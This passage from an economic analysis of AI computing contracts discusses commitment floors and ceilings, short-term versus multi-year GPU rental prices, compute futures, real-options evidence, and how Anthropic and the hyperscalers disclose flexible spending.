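The headline total for a contract can be a floor (the least the buyer will pay), a ceiling (the most), or an estimate that may turn out too high or too low. The same deal can have both a floor and a ceiling. For example, Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion, but it described the capacity as "up to five gigawatts" in an announcement that GIC published.

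Amazon's minimum would probably pay for only a small part of the five gigawatts. Nscale is charging Anthropic about $16 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, Amazon's minimum, which averages $11 billion a year, would buy about 0.7 gigawatts. Amazon may charge much less, but even at half Nscale's price the minimum would buy only 1.4 gigawatts.

Adding minimum commitments to maximum ones gives a misleading total. Kahn reports that Anthropic had pledged "at least $389.9 billion" to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. That adds the three minimum cloud commitments in the first filing, $269.4 billion in total, to the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, because either company can end those agreements in 2027.

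Four questions help to tell what a total means:

1. How much would the buyer owe if it used nothing from now on? That amount is the floor. "At least" and "regardless of usage" usually indicate one, while "up to" indicates a ceiling.
2. Who can end the contract, how soon and at what cost? If either side can leave, only the payments due before the earliest exit are firm, plus any fee for leaving.
3. Does something have to happen first, and who controls it? If the supplier still needs financing or a building, the buyer may owe nothing yet, but it may not be free to leave either.
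4. Are the price and quantity fixed? If not, the total is an estimate.

By this test, SpaceX's $120.5 billion and Nscale's $44.6 billion are ceilings, and the $125 to $150 billion for later TPU capacity is an estimate. The test works only when the contract terms are public. An earlier report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, while the first filing gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over just over seven years. Both could be right if the larger figure included spending above the minimum or the later TPU capacity. Zinner concludes that readers can't tell from the filing whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

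## What do buyers pay for short commitments?

In autumn 2026, a company that rented AI chips for a few months paid about $40 million a year per megawatt, while companies that committed for five years paid $10 to $19 million. Buyers on short contracts were paying to get chips quickly during a shortage, which probably explains more of the difference than the freedom to leave does.

### Prices by length of commitment

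Cape Fear Advisors gathered these prices from the sellers' disclosures, except for the SpaceX range, which the bank HSBC estimated. A megawatt-year is one megawatt of capacity for one year.

| How long the buyer is bound | Contract | Price per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million |
| About six months, including notice | SpaceX with Anthropic and with Google | $22 to $50 million |
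| Three years | IREN's recent contracts | Over $20 million |
| Five years | IREN with Nvidia | $18.2 to $18.7 million |
| Five years or more | Nscale's average | $13.5 million |
| Five years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7 million |

CoreWeave and IREN published the prices for contracts of three to six months and of three years. For longer contracts, Cape Fear Advisors divided each contract's value by its capacity and length, so the price depends on whether capacity is measured in gross or IT megawatts. IREN (2026) announced that Nvidia would pay $3.4 billion over five years for chips in 60 megawatts of existing data centers, or about $11 million per megawatt-year. Cape Fear Advisors treats the 60 megawatts as gross power and applies IREN's ratio of 1.6 gross megawatts per IT megawatt, which raises the price to about $18 million per IT megawatt-year. The Energy Mag reports that Microsoft's contract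 covers four deployments of 50 IT megawatts each, so its price needs no conversion.

According to Pulse 2.0's *IREN*, talks on new three-year contracts have reached about $25 million, and IREN expects its recent ones to pay back their cost in about two years. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that shorter contracts typically bring higher prices and margins.

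### When the short contract is cheaper

A five-year contract at $18.5 million per megawatt per year, the middle of Nvidia's range, costs $92.5 million per megawatt. At $40 million a year, a buyer would spend the same amount in about 2.3 years. Counting interest at 10 percent shortens this break-even time to about two years, because the buyer on the long contract pays much of the money later. The break-even time is also shorter when the comparison is with the cheaper five-year contracts.

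| Five-year contract | Total per megawatt | Time the same money buys at $40 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, $18.5 million a year | $92.5 million | 2.3 years |
| Nscale's average, $13.5 million a year | $67 million | 1.7 years |
| Microsoft, $9.7 million a year | $48.5 million | 1.2 years |

A buyer that could get either contract might choose the short one because it expects to need the chips for less than 2.3 years, or because it needs them for longer but expects prices to fall. If it kept renewing for five years, short-term prices would have to fall by about 40 percent every year for the total to stay below $92.5 million. If it signed a one-year contract and then a four-year one, the second would have to cost less than $13.1 million a year.

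A buyer may also choose a short contract because its own capacity is on the way. A company whose data center opens in a year pays $40 million for the year in between, and would have little use for the other four years of a five-year contract. Such a buyer can be very confident about demand and still choose the short contract.

In principle, even this company could sign for five years and rent out the last four. That would be cheaper than the short contract if it could charge more than $13.1 million a year. If it chooses the short contract anyway, it may expect rents to fall below that level, or the long contract may forbid subletting. It may also lack the credit for a long contract, or be unable to get long-term capacity soon enough.

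The right to leave after three years costs much less. At $20 million a year, a three-year contract costs only $1.5 million a year more than Nvidia's five-year contract, or $6.5 million more at the price IREN was discussing. Most of the increase to $40 million occurs between three-year contracts and those lasting a few months. This fits a market in which buyers pay a lot to use chips now and less for the right to stop using them later, although the contracts also differ in other ways.

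### Why the gap is not a pure option premium

A buyer with a three-month contract has no right to continue at the same price. A customer whose CoreWeave contract ended in July 2026, for example, would have had no protection against that month's price increase. The buyer pays the market price, as in the earlier example where either side could leave, and there is no reason for that price to include an option premium.

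Short contracts can cost more per year than long ones even without uncertainty, if everyone expects prices to fall. Suppose buyers and sellers all expect new data centers to bring rents down from $40 million in the first year to an average of $13.1 million a year over the next four. A seller would then earn the same $92.5 million from a one-year contract followed by four cheaper years as from a five-year contract at $18.5 million a year.

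CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that demand would exceed supply for the foreseeable future, and that in the meantime CoreWeave could use shorter contracts to "extract additional margin". When an analyst asked how much of the higher margin on recent contracts came from their shorter length, Intrator said the causes were "difficult to deconstruct".

The contracts in the table also differ in much more than length:

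- **Chips, dates and buyers.** Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $5.27 per chip-hour and Google about $11.46, although both contracts have the same 90-day exit. That is a ratio of 2.2, as large as the one between CoreWeave's $40 million and Nvidia's $18.5 million. Nvidia also pays almost twice as much as Microsoft for the same five years.
- **Credit.** IREN borrows at about 7.1 percent for its Microsoft contract and 9 percent for customers with weaker credit. On $29 million of chips per megawatt, that adds only about $0.6 million a year. A weaker customer is also more likely to stop paying, which could justify a larger increase.
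- **Shares.** When IREN signed the contract with Nvidia, it also gave Nvidia rights to buy up to 30 million IREN shares, valued at $793 million. IREN says it granted them in connection with chip supplies. If they were entirely a discount on the computing, Nvidia's price would fall from $18.5 million to about $14 million.
- **Prepayments.** IREN's recent customers pay about half the cost of the chips in advance. If those chips cost as much as Microsoft's, the advance is roughly a quarter of a three-year contract. Customers lend this money without interest, so the stated price is a little too low.
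- **Megawatts.** CoreWeave doesn't say whether its $40 million is per gross or IT megawatt. If it is gross, the price is $64 million per IT megawatt at IREN's ratio, and the break-even against Nvidia's contract drops from 2.3 years to 1.4.

Financing also gives sellers a reason to discount long contracts, since lenders want to know that rent will repay the loan. Lenders have started to accept less certainty. In August, CoreWeave (2026) closed a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years but is backed by contracts that last three years on average, so the lenders are counting on someone to rent the chips after the contracts end. Intrator said that many ordinary businesses want computing for two or three years, and that CoreWeave could not easily serve them before it had this kind of loan. If more lenders follow, the price gap could narrow without anyone changing their view of future demand.

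Customers are becoming an alternative source of funding. In the third quarter they advanced CoreWeave $2.1 billion, more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). A seller that can collect this much in advance has less need for a five-year commitment.

Nvidia also supports the neoclouds through commitments to them, which totaled $36 billion by late July 2026. Under these commitments, a neocloud has a real option to stop supplying Nvidia and sell to someone else at a better price. Because it can fall back on Nvidia, it risks less by renting its chips out for short periods.

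The three-year A100 renewal at one-year prices is an exception, and financing may explain it too. Agrawal said that by the end of a first contract the rent has repaid the loan on the chips, so CoreWeave would not need to offer a discount to satisfy a lender. The customer evidently did not expect rents on such an old chip to drop sharply before 2029, though this is only one customer's judgment about one chip.

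### Anthropic's short-term computing

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its spending on computing and infrastructure. In its amended prospectus, which Cape Fear Advisors quote, Anthropic says this computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, but doesn't say how much more.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
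|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributes the fall in its margin primarily to its purchases of short-term computing. It attributes its $567 million operating loss mainly to the same purchases and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

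The purchases could still have been sensible. Suppose short-term computing costs twice as much as long-term computing and every unit brings in the same revenue. The $5.0 billion would then have bought about a third of Anthropic's computing and brought in about $5.8 billion. At three times the long-term price, the revenue would have been only $4.3 billion. But Anthropic might accept a loss for a few months rather than turn customers away, since many of them can leave with little notice. The calculation is rough because Anthropic also uses computing to train new models, which earn nothing until later.

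Anthropic's short-term computing looks more like a stopgap than a deliberate purchase of flexibility, since the company buys it when demand is high and plans to replace it. Much of it may have come from SpaceX, whose largest customer paid $5.03 billion that quarter. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, though neither company has confirmed it. If Bloomberg is right, the short commitment was at least partly the seller's choice, because Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for it.

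The arrangement gives Anthropic some flexibility, because it can drop the expensive computing once the replacement arrives. Its behavior in 2027 and 2028 should show how much it values this flexibility. If Anthropic keeps renting large amounts for short periods after its own capacity has opened, it is probably paying to keep its choices open. If it stops, it paid the high price mainly because it had ordered too little in advance.

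### Rental indices and futures

Data companies now publish regular prices for renting AI chips, but the prices differ depending on whether they come from transactions or advertisements. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of neocloud transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was 29 percent higher, at $3.53, but was based on only 36 listings.

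Newer chips cost far more to rent, and their prices can change quickly. In the week to November 28, the B200's price rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, while the B300's fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B300's premium over the B200 therefore fell from 27 percent to 14 percent in a week.

If weekly changes of about 5 percent were typical and independent, they would imply a yearly volatility of 35 to 40 percent. At that level, the standard investment rule strongly favors delay when waiting costs little. But one week is far too short to measure volatility, and some of the movement may be noise, since the B200 and B300 are similar chips. A data center's value also depends on years of rent, which may be steadier than weekly prices.

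Futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for a later date, would show what traders expect to pay later. In August, CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, announced that futures on H100 and B200 rents would start trading on October 5. Each contract would cover one chip for 730 hours, or one month, according to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). At $2.74 an hour, an H100 contract would be worth about $2,000. An AI lab could buy these futures to guard against rising rents, and a neocloud could sell them to guard against falling ones.

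CME missed the October date because it lacked approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). CME had already complained about the long review, pointing out that the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). By October 29 the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions about such contracts, and exchanges were still preparing to launch them (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). CME's competitor ICE plans futures based on an index by the company Ornn that counts only completed trades (Markets Media, *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*).

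Silicon Data, which produces the indices for CME's futures, already publishes forward price curves up to 36 months ahead, according to 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. The same article points out that nobody can store computing. A trader can buy oil or gold now, store it and deliver it later, which ties its futures price to today's price. An unused hour on a chip is lost, so the price of a future on next year's rent can move much more freely with expectations about that year. The futures price can also include a risk premium, so it is not a pure forecast.

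The futures would not directly measure expected volatility either. Options on the futures would, because their prices rise when traders expect larger price movements. CME's contracts also track hourly, on-demand rents at neoclouds and exclude hyperscalers, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. They would therefore be a better guide to what Anthropic pays for short-term computing than to what Microsoft pays over five years.

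Rental prices alone are weak evidence about AI progress. Better AI can raise rents by making each chip more useful, but so can a delay in building power lines. Better chips can lower rents on older ones even while AI advances quickly. Comparing forward rents across chip generations would help a little. If they stayed high for every generation, traders would probably be expecting demand to keep exceeding supply. If only the older chips became cheaper, traders would more likely be expecting better hardware. Neither result would show whether the demand came from systems close to AGI or from ordinary business software. The forward curves also end after 36 months, so they can't be used to distinguish traders who expect AGI in 2031 from those who expect it in 2050.

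## Do companies use their rights to stop or expand?

An option is worth its calculated value only if its owner uses it when they should. In the widget example, waiting is worth $386 because the firm does not build if the price falls. If its managers would sometimes build anyway, perhaps because they had already announced the factory, waiting is worth less. If they would build after more than 76 percent of price falls, the firm is better off building today.

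Economists have tested how owners use rights to stop or expand in industries with long records of prices and decisions. AI companies have dropped, declined and kept such rights, but outsiders know their reasons mostly from short statements and unnamed sources.

### Land, gold, condominiums and oil

Quigg (1993), in *Empirical Testing of Real Option-Pricing Models*, used about 2,700 sales of undeveloped land in Seattle in the late 1970s to test whether buyers pay for the right to choose when to build. Quigg estimated the value of the best building for each plot from sales of developed properties, then subtracted the construction cost to get the plot's value to someone who built at once. Quigg then used an option model to estimate a second value that included the right to wait.

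In Quigg's study, the right to wait helped explain the prices buyers paid, and on average it made up 6 percent of the land's value. The prices also implied a yearly volatility of 18 to 28 percent for individual properties, close to the range Pindyck considers conservative. However, Quigg had to estimate the value of buildings that did not exist, and an error there would change the 6 percent figure. The study also shows only that buyers pay for the option, not whether they use it well.

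In *When Are Real Options Exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (2002) recorded when 285 North American gold mines opened and closed between 1988 and 1997. Because closing and reopening a mine are both expensive, real options theory predicts that owners will run a mine at a loss for a while in case the gold price recovers, and will leave a closed mine shut until the price is well above its running costs. More volatile prices should make owners slower to close or reopen a mine.

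The mines broadly fitted this prediction. Closures depended on the gold price, its volatility, and each mine's operating costs and reserves. But a company's decision about one mine also depended on how profitable its other mines were, which should not matter if each mine is a separate option. Similarly, a hyperscaler's decision to abandon a data center could depend on the profits of its other businesses as well as the data center's own value.

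The effect of rivals is clearest in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, a 2009 study by Bulan, Mayer and Somerville of 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. A one-standard-deviation rise in the volatility of returns made a developer 13 percent less likely to start building in a given period, the same effect as a 9 percent fall in prices. Having more potential competitors nearby cancelled out the delay caused by risks specific to a project. Bulan and colleagues take this as support for real options over simple risk aversion, because nearby rivals would give a developer no reason to be less averse to risk.

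In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment: Evidence from Texas Oil Drilling*, Kellogg (2014) tested whether companies postpone as much drilling as they should under real-options theory when oil prices become more uncertain. The study covers about 1,150 wells drilled between 1993 and 2003 in fields that each had a single operator, so no rival could drain the same oil first. These were extra wells in known fields, which left the oil price as the main uncertainty. Kellogg measured expected volatility from the prices of options on oil futures. When it rose, companies postponed about as much drilling as he calculated they should.

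These studies are good evidence that companies use real options in practice, at least when conditions are favorable. A mine owner can look up the gold price every day, and an oil company can see how much traders expect the oil price to move. A company deciding whether to build for AI demand in 2030 has no comparable figure.

### When nobody has defined failure

Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that many business projects do not fit real options theory, because managers have no clear point at which to give up. The holder of a share option can see whether the share price is above the exercise price. A manager whose new product fails in one market can propose another market, or another version of the technology. Each proposal may be reasonable, and nobody can prove that every possible use will fail. So a small first investment meant to limit the loss can lead to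 a series of further ones.

The cost of never stopping can be large. In the staged data-center example, the site was worth $5.5 billion because its owner would stop after bad news. If the owner always put up the building and installed the chips, the same site would be worth minus $1.5 billion.

A company can avoid this trap by setting strict conditions for abandonment in advance. But Adner and Levinthal point out that such conditions also stop it from pursuing good opportunities it discovers along the way. They therefore recommend using real-options reasoning only when the company can specify in advance what it is testing and when it will quit.

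McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004) replied in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that this limit is too narrow, because the chance to discover new uses is a large part of what an early investment buys. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real Options Pricing and Organizations*, defended the theory's link to market prices, which gives managers an outside check on their own hopes for a project. Both replies have merit, but a manager can still always find another reason to continue. In *Throwing Good Money after Bad?*, Guler (2007) found evidence of this problem among US venture capital firms, which became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more funding rounds, even when its prospects were worsening.

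Data-center contracts vary in how well they meet Adner and Levinthal's condition. Meta must decide by a known date whether to renew the Hyperion lease, and the guarantee quantifies its loss if it leaves. A plan to stop if AI progress disappoints is much vaguer. If a large training run gives poor results, a lab can blame the data or say the next model needs more computing. It can also use the chips to serve customers, which is a sensible use of the option to switch if the customers pay enough but otherwise an excuse for not stopping.

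### Microsoft's pause in 2025

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two data-center operators. A month later they estimated that Microsoft had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the US and Europe over six months. They based these figures on conversations in the industry, and Microsoft did not confirm them.

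Microsoft confirmed a smaller pullback. It said in April that it was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects", including $1 billion of planned data centers in Licking County, Ohio. It stopped before paying for buildings or chips, when stopping is cheapest. It kept the Ohio land and said farmers could go on using two of the three sites. Microsoft also stood by its plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in the fiscal year ending that June.

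Outsiders have offered different reasons for the pause:

- **Demand.** TD Cowen first suggested that Microsoft had more capacity than its own forecasts required. It later put more weight on a decision not to support additional training by OpenAI. Microsoft's published terms fit the second explanation. In January 2025 it gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing and kept a right of first refusal, which let it take on new OpenAI capacity or leave it to someone else.
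- **Chip design.** Around the turn of the year, Microsoft paused early work on part of its campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and said it was reviewing how recent changes in technology might affect the design.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the second reason at more length in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Nadella did not want to build several gigawatts to one specification, or carry years of depreciation on one generation of chips, because power and cooling needs change with each generation. By the time of the interview, the pause had ended and Microsoft was short of capacity, so Nadella had a motive to present the pause as foresight. The Wisconsin statement makes his explanation more credible because Microsoft issued it while the work was stopped, but it does not show that chip design also explains the leases.

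Microsoft quickly resumed expanding. Its capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and it said it would roughly double its data-center footprint over the next two years. It also rented capacity from neoclouds, including under a contract with Nebius worth at least $17.4 billion. Amy Hood, the finance chief, told investors that she had expected supply to catch up with demand and that it had not.

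The shortage suggests that Microsoft underestimated demand, but not that every pause was a mistake. A site that Microsoft dropped in early 2025 might not have opened until 2027, in which case it could not have relieved a shortage in 2025, though a building close to completion could have. Without a list of the abandoned sites and their opening dates, outsiders can't work out how much income Microsoft lost by pausing.

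### The CoreWeave option

In March 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Microsoft had declined an option to buy nearly $12 billion of additional computing from CoreWeave, and that OpenAI had taken the capacity instead. CoreWeave announced an $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI that month, but Microsoft's option is known only from Semafor's report.

The *Financial Times* had reported a few days earlier that Microsoft was withdrawing from some of its agreements with CoreWeave because of delays. CoreWeave denied that any customer had cancelled a contract or abandoned a commitment. That denial is consistent with Semafor's report, because declining an option to buy more doesn't break a commitment.

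Microsoft's decision mattered greatly to CoreWeave, which had earned 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, but it is weak evidence about overall demand for AI computing. OpenAI, which had relied on Microsoft for its computing, now bought some directly, and by September 2025 it had raised its contracts with CoreWeave to as much as $22.4 billion. Someone who followed only Microsoft's decisions would have missed that OpenAI had replaced it as a buyer, and would have concluded that demand at CoreWeave had fallen.

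### Nvidia's letter to OpenAI

Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in September 2025. OpenAI was to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in steps, as each gigawatt came into use. At Jensen Huang's later estimate of $50 billion a gigawatt, Nvidia's full investment would have covered about a fifth of the cost of the 10 gigawatts.

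The letter did not bind either company. Nvidia warned in its next quarterly report that the two might not reach a final agreement. In January 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the plan had stalled and that Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had privately criticized OpenAI's business discipline. Huang denied being unhappy with OpenAI and said Nvidia would still invest.

Nvidia and OpenAI settled on a smaller investment. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion as part of a $110 billion funding round, and that it would use 5 gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Huang said in March that the full $100 billion was probably "not in the cards" because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

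The documented change was in the financing. Nvidia had planned to release the $100 billion as data centers opened, but instead bought a fixed amount of equity. The $100 billion should never have been counted in total firm AI spending, so its disappearance doesn't reduce that total.

### OpenAI's smaller spending figure

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030. According to CNBC's unnamed source, OpenAI wanted to tie its spending more closely to expected revenue, after investors worried that its plans were too large.

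The second figure is less than half the first, but it covers about five years instead of eight, so average annual spending falls by 31 percent, from $175 billion to $120 billion. Even that may overstate the change, because a growing company spends less in the early years of a plan. If OpenAI had planned to raise spending by 20 percent a year, a $1.4 trillion plan would have included about $630 billion in its first five years.

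The two totals may also count different things, since Altman spoke of commitments and the later figure was a spending target. OpenAI may have reduced its plans, postponed part of them or described a shorter period. An outsider would need the planned spending for each year, before and after the change, to tell which of these happened, and OpenAI has not published it.

### The Abilene expansion

The campus in Abilene, Texas, was the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. The developer Crusoe builds it, Oracle leases it, and OpenAI uses the computing. The original plan was for about 1.2 gigawatts. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand the campus to about 2 gigawatts, after long financing negotiations and changes in OpenAI's needs.

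Oracle called the reports false and said the existing project was on schedule. OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, Sachin Katti, confirmed that the company had considered expanding Abilene further but decided to put the additional capacity elsewhere. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Oracle was mainly defending the 1.2 gigawatts already under way.

CNBC gave another reason for the decision. Power for the expansion was about a year away, and OpenAI hoped to have newer Nvidia chips in larger clusters at other sites by then. If so, OpenAI declined to expand for much the same reason Nadella gave for Microsoft's pause. Financing, site and chip design could all have mattered, and public statements do not show which was decisive.

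Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit on the space and was helping to bring in Meta as a tenant. The deposit resembles an option premium because it held the site for a future user of Nvidia's chips. Meta did not take the site, but later in March Crusoe announced that it would build 900 megawatts at Abilene for Microsoft, which had been pausing projects a year earlier.

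### Lambda's missed deadline

Anthropic's contract with Lambda is an example of an exit right that its owner has so far chosen not to use. Anthropic agreed to the six-year deal at the end of August 2026, according to *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026). *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (CNA, 2026) reports that the computing would come from a site in Nueces County, Texas, that the former cryptocurrency miner Hut 8 is developing.

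Anthropic disclosed on November 2 that $34.9 billion of its commitment would end if Lambda did not secure a lease on the building, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Eight days later, Anthropic told investors that Lambda had missed a deadline. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) reports that the contract now allowed Anthropic to cancel, but that the company had no current intention of doing so.

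Accounts of the deadline differ. 金融界 writes that Lambda failed to finish the data center in time, while the technology analyst Patience writes that it missed a deadline for the lease. The lease deadline is more likely, because it matches the condition in the earlier filing and because a deadline to finish a large data center about ten weeks after signing would be strange.

Anthropic's own demand had not fallen. In the month before the November 10 filing, it agreed to buy about $10 billion more computing from Microsoft and Google through 2033. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT. Some of those limits come from the plan a customer has chosen rather than from a shortage of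 chips.

A company short of computing has little reason to cancel a contract for more of it, even if delivery is late. Leaving Lambda would cost Anthropic about $7 billion over six years if a replacement cost 20 percent more, and would save the same amount if it cost 20 percent less. Anthropic can wait to see which is true until its right to cancel expires, and can meanwhile use that right to ask Lambda for better terms. The right is therefore valuable even if Anthropic never cancels. But by waiting, Anthropic might lose time it could have spent arranging capacity elsewhere.

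The change here was on the supplier's side, and other suppliers may run into similar trouble. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15 percent. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company's support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective", and would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and working capacity. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Elon Musk wrote in late October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. Musk's SpaceX competes with the neoclouds for customers, so his description calls for some caution, but it is consistent with the yield on CoreWeave's bonds.

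If neoclouds can't borrow, they will miss more deadlines, which will give their customers more rights to cancel. A rise in cancellations would then partly reflect the price of credit, and could happen even if customers still wanted every chip.

### Has any company left because it expected AGI later?

None of these companies has publicly said that it left a project or declined to expand one because it now expects AGI later. The reasons on record concern chip design, financing, the choice of site and a supplier's missed deadline. Reports and analysts also cite weaker demand at one company and investors' worries about cost.

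Microsoft comes closest to an exception. In an interview published in February 2025, two days before TD Cowen's first note, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Dwarkesh Patel that announcing an AGI milestone would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed judging AI by its effect on economic growth. He also expected companies to build too much computing and said he looked forward to leasing it cheaply in 2027 and 2028. He was skeptical of talk about AGI and saw an advantage in waiting, but the reason he gave for waiting was the future price of computing, and his remarks do not show that he had recently changed when he expected AGI.

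Some investors had suggested that Microsoft was cutting back because of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had been cheap to train, which raised the possibility that AI would need fewer chips. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, argued publicly at the time that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it. If he believed this, the model gave Microsoft no reason to cut back.

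The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that expected AGI dates played no part in these decisions. A company that came to expect AGI five years later than it had before would probably lower its revenue forecast, and could truthfully tell investors that it was adjusting to demand. It would have little reason to mention AGI, especially if it were trying to raise money. Internal forecasts from before and after a decision could settle the question, but none of these companies has published them.

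The timing also limits what the AI cases can show about companies' willingness to stop. TD Cowen reported that Google and Meta took over some of the capacity Microsoft dropped, OpenAI took the CoreWeave capacity, and Microsoft took the space at Abilene. It is easy to give up a project when another company wants it. The gold-mine owners had to decide what to do when the price had fallen for everyone, and AI companies have not yet had to make that decision about data centers full of their own chips.

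## How much of the spending is still flexible?

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts for about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. It told investors that $213.8 billion of this, or 24 percent, depended on some condition or came with a right to end the contract. That share is a poor measure of how much Anthropic could choose not to spend, because it includes contracts that end only if a supplier fails and almost certainly leaves out the cancellable part of the SpaceX agreements. Other ways of counting give shares from 15 to 35 percent, or more if Anthropic can resell computing it doesn't need. The hyperscalers' published totals can't be used to estimate even a rough share.

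### Four classes of spending

| Class | What belongs in it | Where companies report it | Can the buyer still avoid the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | Payments for land, buildings, chips and computing | Capital spending and operating costs | No, but it may recover the reuse value |
| Firm commitments | Signed contracts with payments owed whatever the buyer uses | Purchase commitments and leases not yet commenced | Only by reselling or subletting |
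| Conditional or terminable commitments | Signed contracts that a condition or an exit right could end | Sometimes in the totals, sometimes in a separate note | Sometimes |
| Announced plans | Forecasts, letters of intent and deals under negotiation | Press releases and investor presentations | Yes |

Spending moves from one class to another as a project advances. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives figures for several of these stages from Alphabet's third-quarter report. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the quarter and $132.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. At the end of September, the company owned $145.3 billion of assets still under construction or assembly and had $213.4 billion of purchase commitments due within 12 months. Much of that $213.4 billion will become capital spending as suppliers deliver, so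 adding a forecast of Alphabet's 2027 capital spending to its commitments would count some equipment twice.

Headline totals can also include deals that nobody has signed. In October, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, that the company's computing bill could reach $750 billion. Up to $150 billion of that, a fifth, was still under negotiation. Two weeks later, Anthropic estimated that it would pay $125 to $150 billion for later deliveries of Google's TPU chips. This may be the same deal after signing.

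### What the hyperscalers report

A lease not yet commenced is a signed lease whose building the landlord has not handed over. US accounting rules keep it off the tenant's balance sheet until the handover. Instead, the tenant reports the sum of all future payments in a footnote, with no discount for time. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) adds up the amounts in the latest footnotes from Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle and gets about $1.3 trillion.

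The table gives the figures for three of them at September 30, 2026.

| Company | Purchase commitments | How it counts them | Leases not yet commenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | At the contractual maximum where price or volume can vary | $130.5 billion, starting 2026 to 2031 |
| Meta | $454.5 billion | Non-cancelable contracts only, at the minimum where amounts can vary | $355.7 billion, starting late 2026 to 2036 |
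| Amazon | $159.6 billion for property and equipment; $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software | At the minimum, without ordinary orders that it can generally cancel | $164.9 billion |

Microsoft and Oracle account for the remaining leases, worth about $653 billion. Microsoft's leases start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2034, and Oracle's start by fiscal 2029. Microsoft does not publish a total for its purchase commitments.

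The purchase commitments are not comparable between companies. If a contract required a buyer to pay at least $10 billion and at most $15 billion, Alphabet would report $15 billion and Meta $10 billion. The totals also include things other than data centers, such as content licenses at Alphabet and virtual-reality hardware at Meta.

Companies' reported commitment totals don't show how much spending they could cancel. Meta and Amazon leave out many cancellable or open-ended contracts, so their totals look almost entirely firm. Meta separately reports up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing over five years, an amount that shrinks if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. That is less than 2 percent of Meta's purchase commitments and leases combined, but the share is low partly because of which contracts Meta counts. Meta also gives no total for its clean-energy contracts, which last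 nine to 25 years and have no fixed volume.

Alphabet's total includes $802.1 billion in commitments lasting more than a year. Open purchase orders make up most of the other $122.3 billion. If Alphabet could cancel all of that $122.3 billion, about 13 percent of its total would be flexible. Its energy contracts are much harder to leave because they run for three to 26 years and generally combine minimum payments with substantial termination fees.

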